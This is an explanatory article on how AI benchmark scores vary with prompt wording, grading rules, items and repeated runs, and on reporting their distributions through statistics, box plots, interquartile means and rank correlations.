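# Reporting distributions of benchmark scores across prompts and subgroups in AI evaluation

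## From model answers to a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers, researchers and governments use benchmarks to compare AI systems, especially large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Some benchmarks have fewer than two hundred questions and others more than ten thousand. Evaluators may put each question to a model several times, or in several wordings, so one test can produce a very large number of results. They usually publish only the average. Reporting the distribution of scores means also publishing how widely the results spread, how low the worst ones are, and which wordings, questions or groups of people the low ones belong to.

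### Putting the question

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, whatever its wording. The evaluator places it in a *prompt template*, the fixed wording and format that surround every item in the test. Evaluators can choose among many templates even for a simple benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four answer options each. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the templates that four public software packages use for GPQA-Diamond. One package, from OpenAI, opens with an instruction to answer the question, then asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line containing "Answer:" and a letter. Another OpenAI package puts the question first and then asks only for the letter. The default temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, is 0 in one package, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

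The evaluator also limits the length of each reply, and setting the limit too low can greatly reduce the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark. Its accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

### Grading the answer

Marking is hard because a right answer can take many forms. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test, which makes the process circular. Human markers are slow and expensive, so most evaluators restrict the permitted answers until a simple program can mark them.

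The simplest such program does *string matching*. It searches the reply for a pattern, such as the letter after "Answer:", and compares the match with the key. The choice of pattern can change the score a good deal. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K under three plausible rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. A template that alters the form of the answer can therefore change the score even when the model solves the same problems.

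Evaluators can score multiple-choice items without a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the evaluator can take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the more common method during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model can continue a text but has not yet learned to answer in a set form. For finished chat models, matching the written answer is standard. The two methods can produce very different scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probability and 45.7% by written answer on the same benchmark, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by option probability and 85.9% by written answer. Evaluators often have to use written answers because many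 companies that serve models over the internet do not release the probabilities.

For computer code, the grader runs the model's program through a set of tests. Questions with no fixed answer usually go to an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is right or good. A judge may mark answers right or wrong or use a finer scale. The software package *UQLM* (2025) offers right or wrong, but also a three-step scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, a five-step scale, and any value between 0 and 1. Judges differ in how they rate the same answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark, and the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, more than any other factor. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine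 countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a judge against human ratings on a representative sample.

Some replies cannot be graded. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends a multiple-choice reply that fits no pattern to an LLM judge, and drops it from the count if the judge cannot grade it either. Epoch AI counted persistent technical errors as wrong answers in an experiment on companies that host open models. Both policies are defensible, but the same model can get a higher score if failures are dropped than if they are counted as wrong.

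### The response table

Grading gives each answer a score of 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong, or a fraction for partial credit. The full record of these scores is the *response table*. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, treats it as the structure common to all AI evaluation, with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a score in each cell, left empty if the system was not tested on that item. For a single model, the rows can be prompt templates instead, and a complete record has a cell for every combination of item, template and repeated run. The toy example below shows one run of three templates on four items.

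| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Template B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Template C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| **Item score** | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% | **67%** |

The model got 8 of its 12 answers right, which gives the 67% in the corner of the table, and most reports would print only that figure. The right-hand column shows scores of 75%, 50% and 75%, so the model does moderately well whichever template the evaluator picks. The bottom row shows 100%, 100%, 67% and 0%, so the model always gets two items right, gets one right on some templates, and always gets one wrong. These two distributions are very different, though they come from the same twelve results and have the same mean. Readers can't work out either distribution from the 67% alone, which is the main argument for publishing item-level data.

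### Four sources of variation

A *score distribution* shows which scores result when one factor varies and how often each one occurs. Four factors can vary here.

| What varies | The question it answers | In the toy table |
|---|---|---|
| Template | How much does the score depend on the wording around the items? | 75%, 50%, 75% |
| Item | Which items does the model fail, and how might it do on others like them? | 100%, 100%, 67%, 0% |
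| Repeated run | Would the model do as well on a second attempt at the same prompt? | Not visible, with one run per cell |
| Subgroup | Does the model do worse for some language, group of people or type of question? | 100% and 33%, if items 1 and 2 are in English and items 3 and 4 in Swahili |

"The distribution of scores" has no definite meaning until an author names one of these. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses Biderman and colleagues' division into items, runs and set-up (the prompt and the scoring method), and specifies that its intervals cover the choice of items but not rewording.

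Repeated runs matter because models usually pick their words partly at random. The model's failure on item 3 under template B may be due to chance rather than the template, and only repeated attempts can show which. If the model got item 3 right in six of ten attempts under template B, the cell would hold 0.6 instead of 0. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run a benchmark such as GPQA-Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully replace repeated runs because, as NAAIMES notes, outputs still vary with factors such as how the provider batches its requests.

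The item distribution is relevant to two measures of accuracy that people often confuse. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the accuracy on exactly these items, from *generalised accuracy*, the expected accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Sometimes only the given items matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. More often, the items represent many others that the benchmark's makers could have written, so chance in the selection of items is also a source of error.

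A *subgroup* is a set of test items that share a feature, such as language. Grouping items this way does not add a fourth source of chance, because any difference between subgroups is already part of the item distribution. Subgroups need separate treatment because a model that fails mostly in Swahili is worse for Swahili speakers than a model with the same number of failures spread across languages.

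### The basic statistics

The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The *median* is the middle score once they are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two. It is one case of a *quantile*, the score below which a stated share of results falls: the median is the 50% quantile, and the 5% quantile has one result in twenty below it. (Four items are far too few for a 5% quantile to mean anything.)

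The *standard deviation* expresses how far individual scores typically lie from their mean. For *n* scores *xᵢ* with mean *x̄*, it is

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ),

and its square is the *variance*. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value that unlimited data would give. For the mean of *n* independent scores it is s/√n.

| | Template scores | Item scores |
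|---|---|---|
| Mean | 67% | 67% |
| Median | 75% | 83% |
| Standard deviation | 14 points | 47 points |
| Standard error of the mean | 8 points | 24 points |

The item scores differ from their mean by 33, 33, 0 and −67 points. The squares of these differences add up to about 6,667. Dividing by 3 gives 2,222, whose square root is 47, and dividing that by √4 gives 24. The 67% score therefore has an uncertainty of 24 points as a forecast for new items under these templates, compared with 8 points as a forecast for new templates on these items. Both figures are very rough because the samples are so small.

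The toy benchmark has four items however often the evaluator asks them, so its twelve cells should not be treated as twelve independent results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling several answers to the same question as if they were independent draws. When every score is 0 or 1, the standard error for *n* independent results is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share correct. Applying this formula to all twelve cells, at 67% correct, would wrongly give a standard error of 14 points.

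Epoch AI tried different templates and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. By the same formula, a score of 77% on 198 items has a standard error of 3 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, to each side. Epoch AI therefore judged the differences not statistically significant, and it saw a similar range with a single unchanged implementation.

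Variances from separate sources add up, so an evaluator can divide the total variance among them. For tables built like the toy one, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variance between item scores to difficulty and the average variance within each item's column to wording. In the toy table, the total variance (dividing by *n*, not *n* − 1) is 2/9. Three-quarters of that, 1/6, is between items, and the remaining 1/18 comes entirely from item 3's column. With one run per cell, the wording share also includes run-to-run chance, so Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

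### Why one mean became the custom

According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, benchmarks appeared in the late 1950s in early work on pattern recognition and grew out of common sense more than scientific principle. The practice of having a whole field work on one shared test came out of a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It was a response to a credibility crisis in language technology, according to Narayanan's *Pre-read* (2024). Ranking entrants on a shared test requires one number for each, as in leaderboards, the public tables that order models by score. Miller describes the resulting attitude as "highest number is best", under which authors put the top result in bold and do not necessarily test whether its lead exceeds chance.

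Cost also discourages evaluators from using many templates and runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's collection includes results for 48 models on the 12,257 items of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. That is 588,336 answers with one template and one run, and ten templates with five runs each would take more than 29 million. Evaluators short of money may be right to cut templates first, at least on tests of this type. Messing found that on MMLU, MMLU-Pro's predecessor, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording only 2.7%. Adding items therefore improved precision more than adding wordings did, until no items were left to add.

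The mean uses every result and is easy to interpret. Here, 67% is the chance of a right answer for an item and template drawn at random from the table. If two models are tested on the same items with the same template and grading, comparing their means is a fair first comparison. Means need more care when groups differ in size. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, Biderman and colleagues report that averaging over subjects instead of over questions shifts the result by several percentage points.

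NAAIMES accepts mean accuracy for headline comparisons but calls it insufficient on its own, and an example from NIST shows why. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, solving word problems about small tables of data and judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more from question to question.

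## Quartiles, outliers and the plots that show them

A mean and a standard deviation describe scores well when the scores cluster evenly around one value. Benchmark scores are often distributed differently, and plotting them is the easiest way to check. A common choice is the *box plot*, which draws the middle half of the scores as a box and marks extreme scores individually.

### Building a box plot

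Suppose an evaluator tests one model on the same items with eleven prompt templates and gets these accuracies, in per cent and in ascending order:

41, 68, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76, 77, 79

The mean is 70.5 and the median, the sixth score, is 73. The *quartiles* are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. With eleven scores, the 25% quantile is halfway between the third and fourth, at 70.5, and the 75% quantile is halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 75.5. The box runs from 70.5 to 75.5, with a line across it at the median. The length of the box, 5 points, is the *interquartile range*.

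The *fences* lie 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the ends of the box. Here that is 7.5 points, so the fences are at 63 and 83, though the plot doesn't show them. Lines called whiskers run from the box to the furthest scores inside the fences, 68 and 79. A score beyond a fence is an *outlier* and gets its own circle, as in the plots of LLM evaluation results in *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025). The only outlier here is 41.

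```
 •                          • •••••••• •     one dot per template
 o                          |--[=|==]--|     box plot
40        50        60        70        80
```

The factor of 1.5 is a convention. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 0.7% of scores lie beyond the fences, so a plot of a thousand such scores will usually contain several outliers that are no cause for concern. A single outlier among only eleven scores, 22 points below the nearest fence, needs an explanation.

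The outlier affects some statistics far more than others.

| | All eleven templates | Without the 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.5 | 73.5 |
| Median | 73 | 73.5 |
| Standard deviation | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| Interquartile range | 5 | 4.5 |

Software packages compute quartiles differently. SAS (2021) counts nine definitions, and the default in SAS software differs from the one shared by R, Julia, SciPy and NumPy. *Quartiles in Elementary Statistics* found five different definitions in a pocket calculator, Excel and three other packages. The figures above follow R's default. Another common method takes the median of the five scores on each side of 73, which gives quartiles of 70 and 76 and fences at 61 and 85. The 41 is an outlier under both methods, but a 62 in its place would be an outlier only under R's default.

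### What an outlier can be

The fences show that 41 is unusual, but not why. Perhaps the model solved the problems but the grader rejected the form of its answers. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describe a GSM8K question on which the grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the model Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the list of options on 950 of the 1,072 questions in one cybersecurity test. The grader took the first option letter it found, so when the model began by repeating the list, the grader recorded its answer as A.

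Better grading can't recover an answer when the reply doesn't contain one. The mathematics template in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) had a box for the answer, with the word ANSWER as a placeholder, and models sometimes returned the placeholder. Those replies contained no answer, so reading a different box changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The paper tested six wordings on six models and reported how often each model echoed the placeholder, separately from its accuracy. An echo is weak evidence about mathematical ability, but it is still a failure for a user who needs an answer.

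A second possibility is a broken item, one with an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. A broken item lowers all eleven template scores together, so it can't explain the 41, but it is one of the most likely explanations when the outlier is an item. In a Thai school exam that Truong and colleagues examined, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three, which removed the right answer from the options. Models that do well on the rest of a test should succeed more often on a valid item than models that do badly, so the researchers searched the response table for items whose results correlated poorly with the others. Experts then read the fifty most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the fifty were flawed.

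Broken items can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before other researchers revised the test, and second from the top afterwards.

The outlier may also be a real failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems many times with different numbers, and found errors that recurred with particular values. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made an unjustified unit conversion when one quantity, a cup of water, had the value 1. The models made these errors themselves, so changing the grader should not remove them.

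Evaluators can tell the causes apart by reading the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends reading many of them before trusting any score. Its rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. The score was 95% after repairs and a change to a less restrictive set of tools, so the repairs may not account for the whole 53-point increase.

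The most useful transcripts from the template that scored 41% are for items the model got right under most other templates. If the replies contain correct answers in an unexpected form, the evaluator can fix the grader and rescore the saved replies. If the replies contain wrong reasoning, the 41% is a true result for that wording.

Deleting the 41 and averaging it in both lose information. Deleting it gives a mean of 73.5 and hides that one plausible wording nearly halves the score. Including it lowers the mean to 70.5, which is below eight of the eleven scores and looks like a slight weakness across all the wordings. Reporting the median of 73, with a sentence about the outlier and its cause, would inform readers better than either mean.

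### Where box plots mislead

A box plot can't show that scores fall into two clusters. For example, if five items have scores of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% and another five have scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100%, no item has a score near 50%. But the box runs from about 11 to 89% with the median at 50%, so a reader would suppose that the model gets a typical item right half the time.

*ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts and gives partial credit for incomplete lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, among the strongest models in the test, tended either to answer a question well or to miss it entirely. Most other models scored zero on many questions, and the rest of their scores were spread over the range.

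Splitting the data sometimes explains the clusters. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) plots the percentage of human students who answered each of 750 questions correctly. The distribution peaked near 20% for questions that asked students to tick every correct option, and between 70% and 80% for single-choice and true-or-false questions. A separate box for each question type would show this difference, which a single box for all 750 would hide.

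Box plots are also unreliable with few scores. Suppose four templates score 0, 75, 75 and 75%. Under R's default definition, the lower quartile is 56.25 and the lower fence is about 28, so the 0 is an outlier. If the software instead takes the median of each half, the lower quartile is 37.5 and the lower fence is about −19, so the plot shows no outlier. With this few scores, it is better to print them all.

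Raw item scores of 0 and 1 cause a different problem. If a model gets 83% of items right, all three quartiles equal 1. The box shrinks to a line, the fences coincide with it, and every wrong answer counts as an outlier. The evaluator has to average the scores first, over repeated runs, templates or related items.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machine maintenance, allows the last kind of grouping because its authors generated all its questions from 118 rules, with about 45 questions per rule. If a model had the same 75% chance of answering every question correctly, its accuracy per rule would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 45), or about 6 points. The average standard deviation over 30 models was 22 points, so some rules were much easier for models than others, which the overall accuracy does not show. The authors also call the distribution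 strongly bimodal (two-peaked), but their averages give weaker support for that. Only 18.8% of rules had accuracies of at most 10% or at least 90%, compared with 31.2% between 40% and 60%.

### Choosing among plots

Other plots avoid some of these problems and have weaknesses of their own.

| Plot | What it draws | Question it answers | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box plot | Quartiles, whiskers and outliers | How do the middle and spread of many groups compare? | Hides clusters and the number of scores |
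| Dot plot | One dot for each score | Which results are extreme, and how many are there? | Dots overlap when there are many |
| Histogram | Bars that count the scores in equal intervals | Do the scores form one cluster or several? | Shape depends on the width of the intervals |
| Violin plot | A smoothed outline of the distribution, mirrored | How do the shapes of several groups compare? | Smoothing can invent a shape from few scores |
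| Cumulative curve | The share of results at or below each score | What share of results misses a required score? | Clusters are hard to see |

For the eleven templates, a histogram with ten-point intervals has one score in the forties, none in the fifties, one in the sixties and nine in the seventies. Five-point intervals would split the nine into groups of five and four. A cumulative curve shows that three of the eleven, or 27%, score 70% or less. A violin plot would draw a smooth bulge around the score of 41%, suggesting that other templates were likely to score in the high thirties or low forties, although only one did.

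A full histogram can also show whether a distribution is bimodal when two summary figures cannot. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling from the time of birth. The questions that all six models answered correctly made up 44.86% of the total, and those that none answered correctly made up 8.19%. The paper describes this distribution as bimodal too. But between one and five models were correct on the other 46.95% of questions, an average of 9.4% per count. The group that no model answered correctly may therefore not be a peak. A histogram with bars for all seven counts, from zero to six, would show whether it is.

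### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has more extreme outliers than question-answering. Researchers often test it on dozens of Atari video games and rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, with no upper limit. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In a 55-game test, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game.

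The median avoids this, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The median is also imprecise when there are few training runs, and most papers had used between three and ten because each run is expensive. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results, and found that medians took 50 to 100 runs to become reasonably precise. When they compared one algorithm with a copy whose scores they had raised by 10%, they needed 100 runs to detect the improvement using the median.

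They recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest 25% and the highest 25% of results and averages the rest. Like the median, it resists outliers, but it uses the values of the middle half of the scores, and it detected the same improvements with far fewer runs than the median. A quarter of the eleven template scores is 2.75, so the evaluator has to drop either two or three from each end. The interquartile mean is 73 in both cases.

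The interquartile mean would still be 73 if the worst template had scored 0 instead of 41. This insensitivity is useful when outliers are mostly lucky high scores, as on Atari. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a good model's outliers are mostly low, and trimming removes the failures that a user may most need to know about. On raw item scores, a model that gets 80% of its answers right has an interquartile mean of 100%, because all its errors fall in the bottom quarter. Evaluators who use the interquartile mean for language models should apply it only to grouped scores and report a low-end figure beside it, such as the minimum or a low quantile.

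Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a *performance profile*, which keeps every result. It is a cumulative curve turned upside down, showing the share of results above each score τ. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, where *xₘₙ* is the score on run *n* of task *m*, its height is

F̂(τ) = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ].

The bracket equals 1 when the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. For the eleven templates, the profile at τ = 70% is 8/11, or 73%. The median is the score at which the curve crosses one half, and the mean is the area under the curve if no score is negative. A single result, however extreme, can change the height at any point by at most 1/(MN).

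An algorithm whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every threshold. On large sets of tasks, the curves usually cross. In the Atari results, the algorithm IQN did better than Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human score and worse at lower ones. The ranking of the algorithms also changed with the summary statistic, because each statistic depends on a different part of the curve. Newer algorithms tended to have higher interquartile means and medians but apparently did worse on games where they were below human level.

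### Question difficulty in GPQA-Diamond

NIST used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question in the GPQA-Diamond science test was for 22 language models. Its figure shows each question's estimated difficulty as a dot, with a box plot for the quartiles and a violin plot for the overall shape. Readers can see any clusters and how many questions each group has, which a box plot alone doesn't show.

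The first part of the figure divides the questions by subject. The chemistry distribution is higher than those for physics and biology, so chemistry was the hardest subject for these models. The second part divides the questions by the difficulty label their writers assigned (hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert). All three medians are close to zero, the middle of the scale, although one would expect the expert questions to be the hardest. The groups differ mainly in spread, which is widest for the hard undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones. A table of averages would have shown almost no difference between the labels because it would have left out the spread.

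NIST offers two explanations for the weak link between labels and difficulty. Humans and language models may find different questions hard, or the labels may be inaccurate even for humans. Readers can't tell from the figure which explanation is right because it contains no human results. NIST also suggests using the difficulty estimates to find questions that may be faulty, and the dots for the hardest questions are the natural place to start.

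The figure describes the 22 models that NIST tested, but newer models score close to the maximum on the benchmark. The testing company Vals AI stopped running it on new releases, and its *GPQA Diamond* page gives a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, or nine wrong answers out of 198. With so few errors, an evaluator can read each one and check whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

### Fifty wordings of one question

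In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) plotted a distribution over prompts for questions with no right answer. They asked models to choose between two baby names, two numbers or two fictional cities. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a language model write paraphrases until they had fifty prompts. They ran each prompt on 200 pairs in both orders, for a total of 400 comparisons per prompt and 20,000 per domain.

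Since no choice is correct, the score is a win rate, such as the share of comparisons won by the name that comes first in the alphabet. Histograms of the fifty win rates show how much the wording matters for each preference. Even if the wording had no effect, the win rates would vary by chance, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for 400 independent comparisons and a true rate of 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the spread was larger than chance could explain in all 21 histograms. The effect was weaker in some other models. In a separate analysis of 14 combinations of model and domain, the spread for Gemini 3 Flash on numbers or names did not significantly exceed the spread expected by chance.

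The researchers then looked at individual outliers. The most extreme was prompt 23, "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always chose the name that came first alphabetically, and in the version with numbers it followed numerical order. The paraphrase had changed the question from one about preference to one about sorting, and a human might well read it the same way, so the outlier is not a grading error or a model failure. Anyone who wants to measure preferences has good reason to exclude prompt 23, provided they report doing so.

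Prompt 18, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", was also an occasional outlier, and the researchers found no clear reason in its wording. In an earlier set of comparisons, Blumer and colleagues measured each prompt's consistency by finding the ranking of names that best fitted its choices and counting the choices that contradicted that ranking. About 28% of choices under prompt 18 contradicted it, one of the two highest rates for names. The wording seems to make the model's choices less stable, though it is unclear why.

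## How much scores change with the wording of the prompt

Blumer and colleagues' fifty prompts concerned preferences, which have no right answer, but rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy on questions that do. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 found changes so large that prompt sensitivity became widely accepted as a weakness of language models. A 2025 paper then argued that most of the variation came from the grading, not the models.

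### Changes of format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied the punctuation after each label, the capitalization, the spacing and the numbering of answer options, so that "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE … ANSWER …". They tested open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen formats for each task. Every prompt included one or five solved examples.

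The *prompt spread* is the best template's score minus the worst template's score. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Scores still varied between templates with more solved examples, larger models and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B, whose largest spread was 87.6.

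No format was good for every model. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Comparing models with a single fixed format can therefore favour one of them. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, a second format reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. In about three-quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

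The size of the effect also depended on the scoring method. On a task that involved sorting passages by type of stereotype, Sclar and colleagues scored the model by the probability it gave each option, and deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When they instead compared the start of the written reply with the answer key, the version with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%. Across all tasks, written answers gave larger spreads, with medians from 12 to 28 points depending on the model. Accuracy was also strongly correlated with the share of replies that contained any valid option, so many low scores reflected unusable replies rather than wrong choices.

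### Three measures

Let *Aᵢ* be a model's accuracy with template *i*. The prompt spread over *m* templates is

spread = maxᵢ Aᵢ − minᵢ Aᵢ.

The eleven template scores in the box plot above span 38 points, or 11 without the outlier. Evaluators also report *s*, the standard deviation of the *m* accuracies.

The spread depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring templates, so adding templates can increase it but never reduce it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads from studies with different numbers of templates are therefore not comparable. The standard deviation does not tend to grow as templates are added.

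Neither measure shows whether wording changes the order of models. For that, evaluators rank *n* models under each of two templates and compute Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *dₖ* is the difference between model *k*'s two ranks. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If two templates rank four models identically except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Averaging ρ over all pairs of templates gives one figure for the benchmark. This figure depends on the choice of models as well as on the wording, because models of nearly equal ability swap places easily.

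### Paraphrases and changed rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the faulty paraphrases by hand. This left about 240 per task on LMENTRY, a set of simple word puzzles, and about 175 per task on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. For 14 more tasks, they used 7 to 12 paraphrases that people had written. They tested 16 open models, and four OpenAI models on a smaller scale.

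Very small edits sometimes had large effects. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter…" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%, while on a similar pair of instructions the smaller Flan-T5-large fell from 54% to 12%. Replacing a final full stop with a colon raised Nous-Hermes's accuracy from 4% to 65%. Each template had only 100 items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Chance can explain many of the small differences between templates, but not changes this large.

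To measure agreement among all the rankings at once, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's *W*,

W = 12 Σ(Rₖ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where *Rₖ* is the sum of model *k*'s ranks over the *m* templates and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and approaches 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Without ties, the mean Spearman correlation equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so with about 200 templates the two figures are almost the same. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. The difference may partly reflect the prompts, since every BIG-bench Hard template included an example of the required answer format.

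The researchers also looked for the two templates whose model rankings differed most on each task. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of eleven models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates gave rankings that mostly disagreed. These extreme pairs are weaker evidence than the values of *W*, because 175 templates form more than 15,000 pairs and the most extreme pair differs partly by chance.

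Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on the user. Someone building a product around one fixed template should compare models by their *maximum* score over templates, and then confirm the winning template on new items. The developer of a general model should report the *average*. For a service with many kinds of prompt, they propose a *combined performance score*:

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)).

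On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B tied for the highest maximum score, 74%, but averaged only 17%. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. The eleven templates above have a maximum of 79% and an average of 70.5%, for a combined score of 0.72. The combined score is harder to interpret than its two parts because different results can produce the same number. A model with 60% on every template scores 0.60, and so does one with a maximum of 90% and an average of 57%. Publishing the maximum and the average separately avoids this problem.

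Some benchmarks now routinely use several prompts for each task. Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) do this for all ten tasks in their Italian benchmark, *Evalita-LLM*. During development they discarded any prompt that worked poorly for all of their trial models, so the scores cover wordings that work for at least one model, not everything a user might type.

### The case that grading causes the variation

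Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. Four were open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral), and the others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers graded answers by the usual automatic rules and again with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each reply with the answer key.

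On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when researchers scored it by answer probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The mean rank correlation between templates was also higher with the judge on all three multiple-choice benchmarks.

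| Benchmark | Answer probabilities, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Answer-probability scoring may misidentify a model's answer under some of the templates. Five of the twelve tell the model to answer in set wording, such as "I have chosen option [choice]", and four number the options instead of lettering them. A model that follows that instruction would begin with "I", so its probabilities for A, B, C and D at the start of the reply may not match the option it would go on to name. Gemma-2's lowest score, 25%, is what guessing among four options would give. An LLM judge reads the whole reply and can find the choice wherever it appears.

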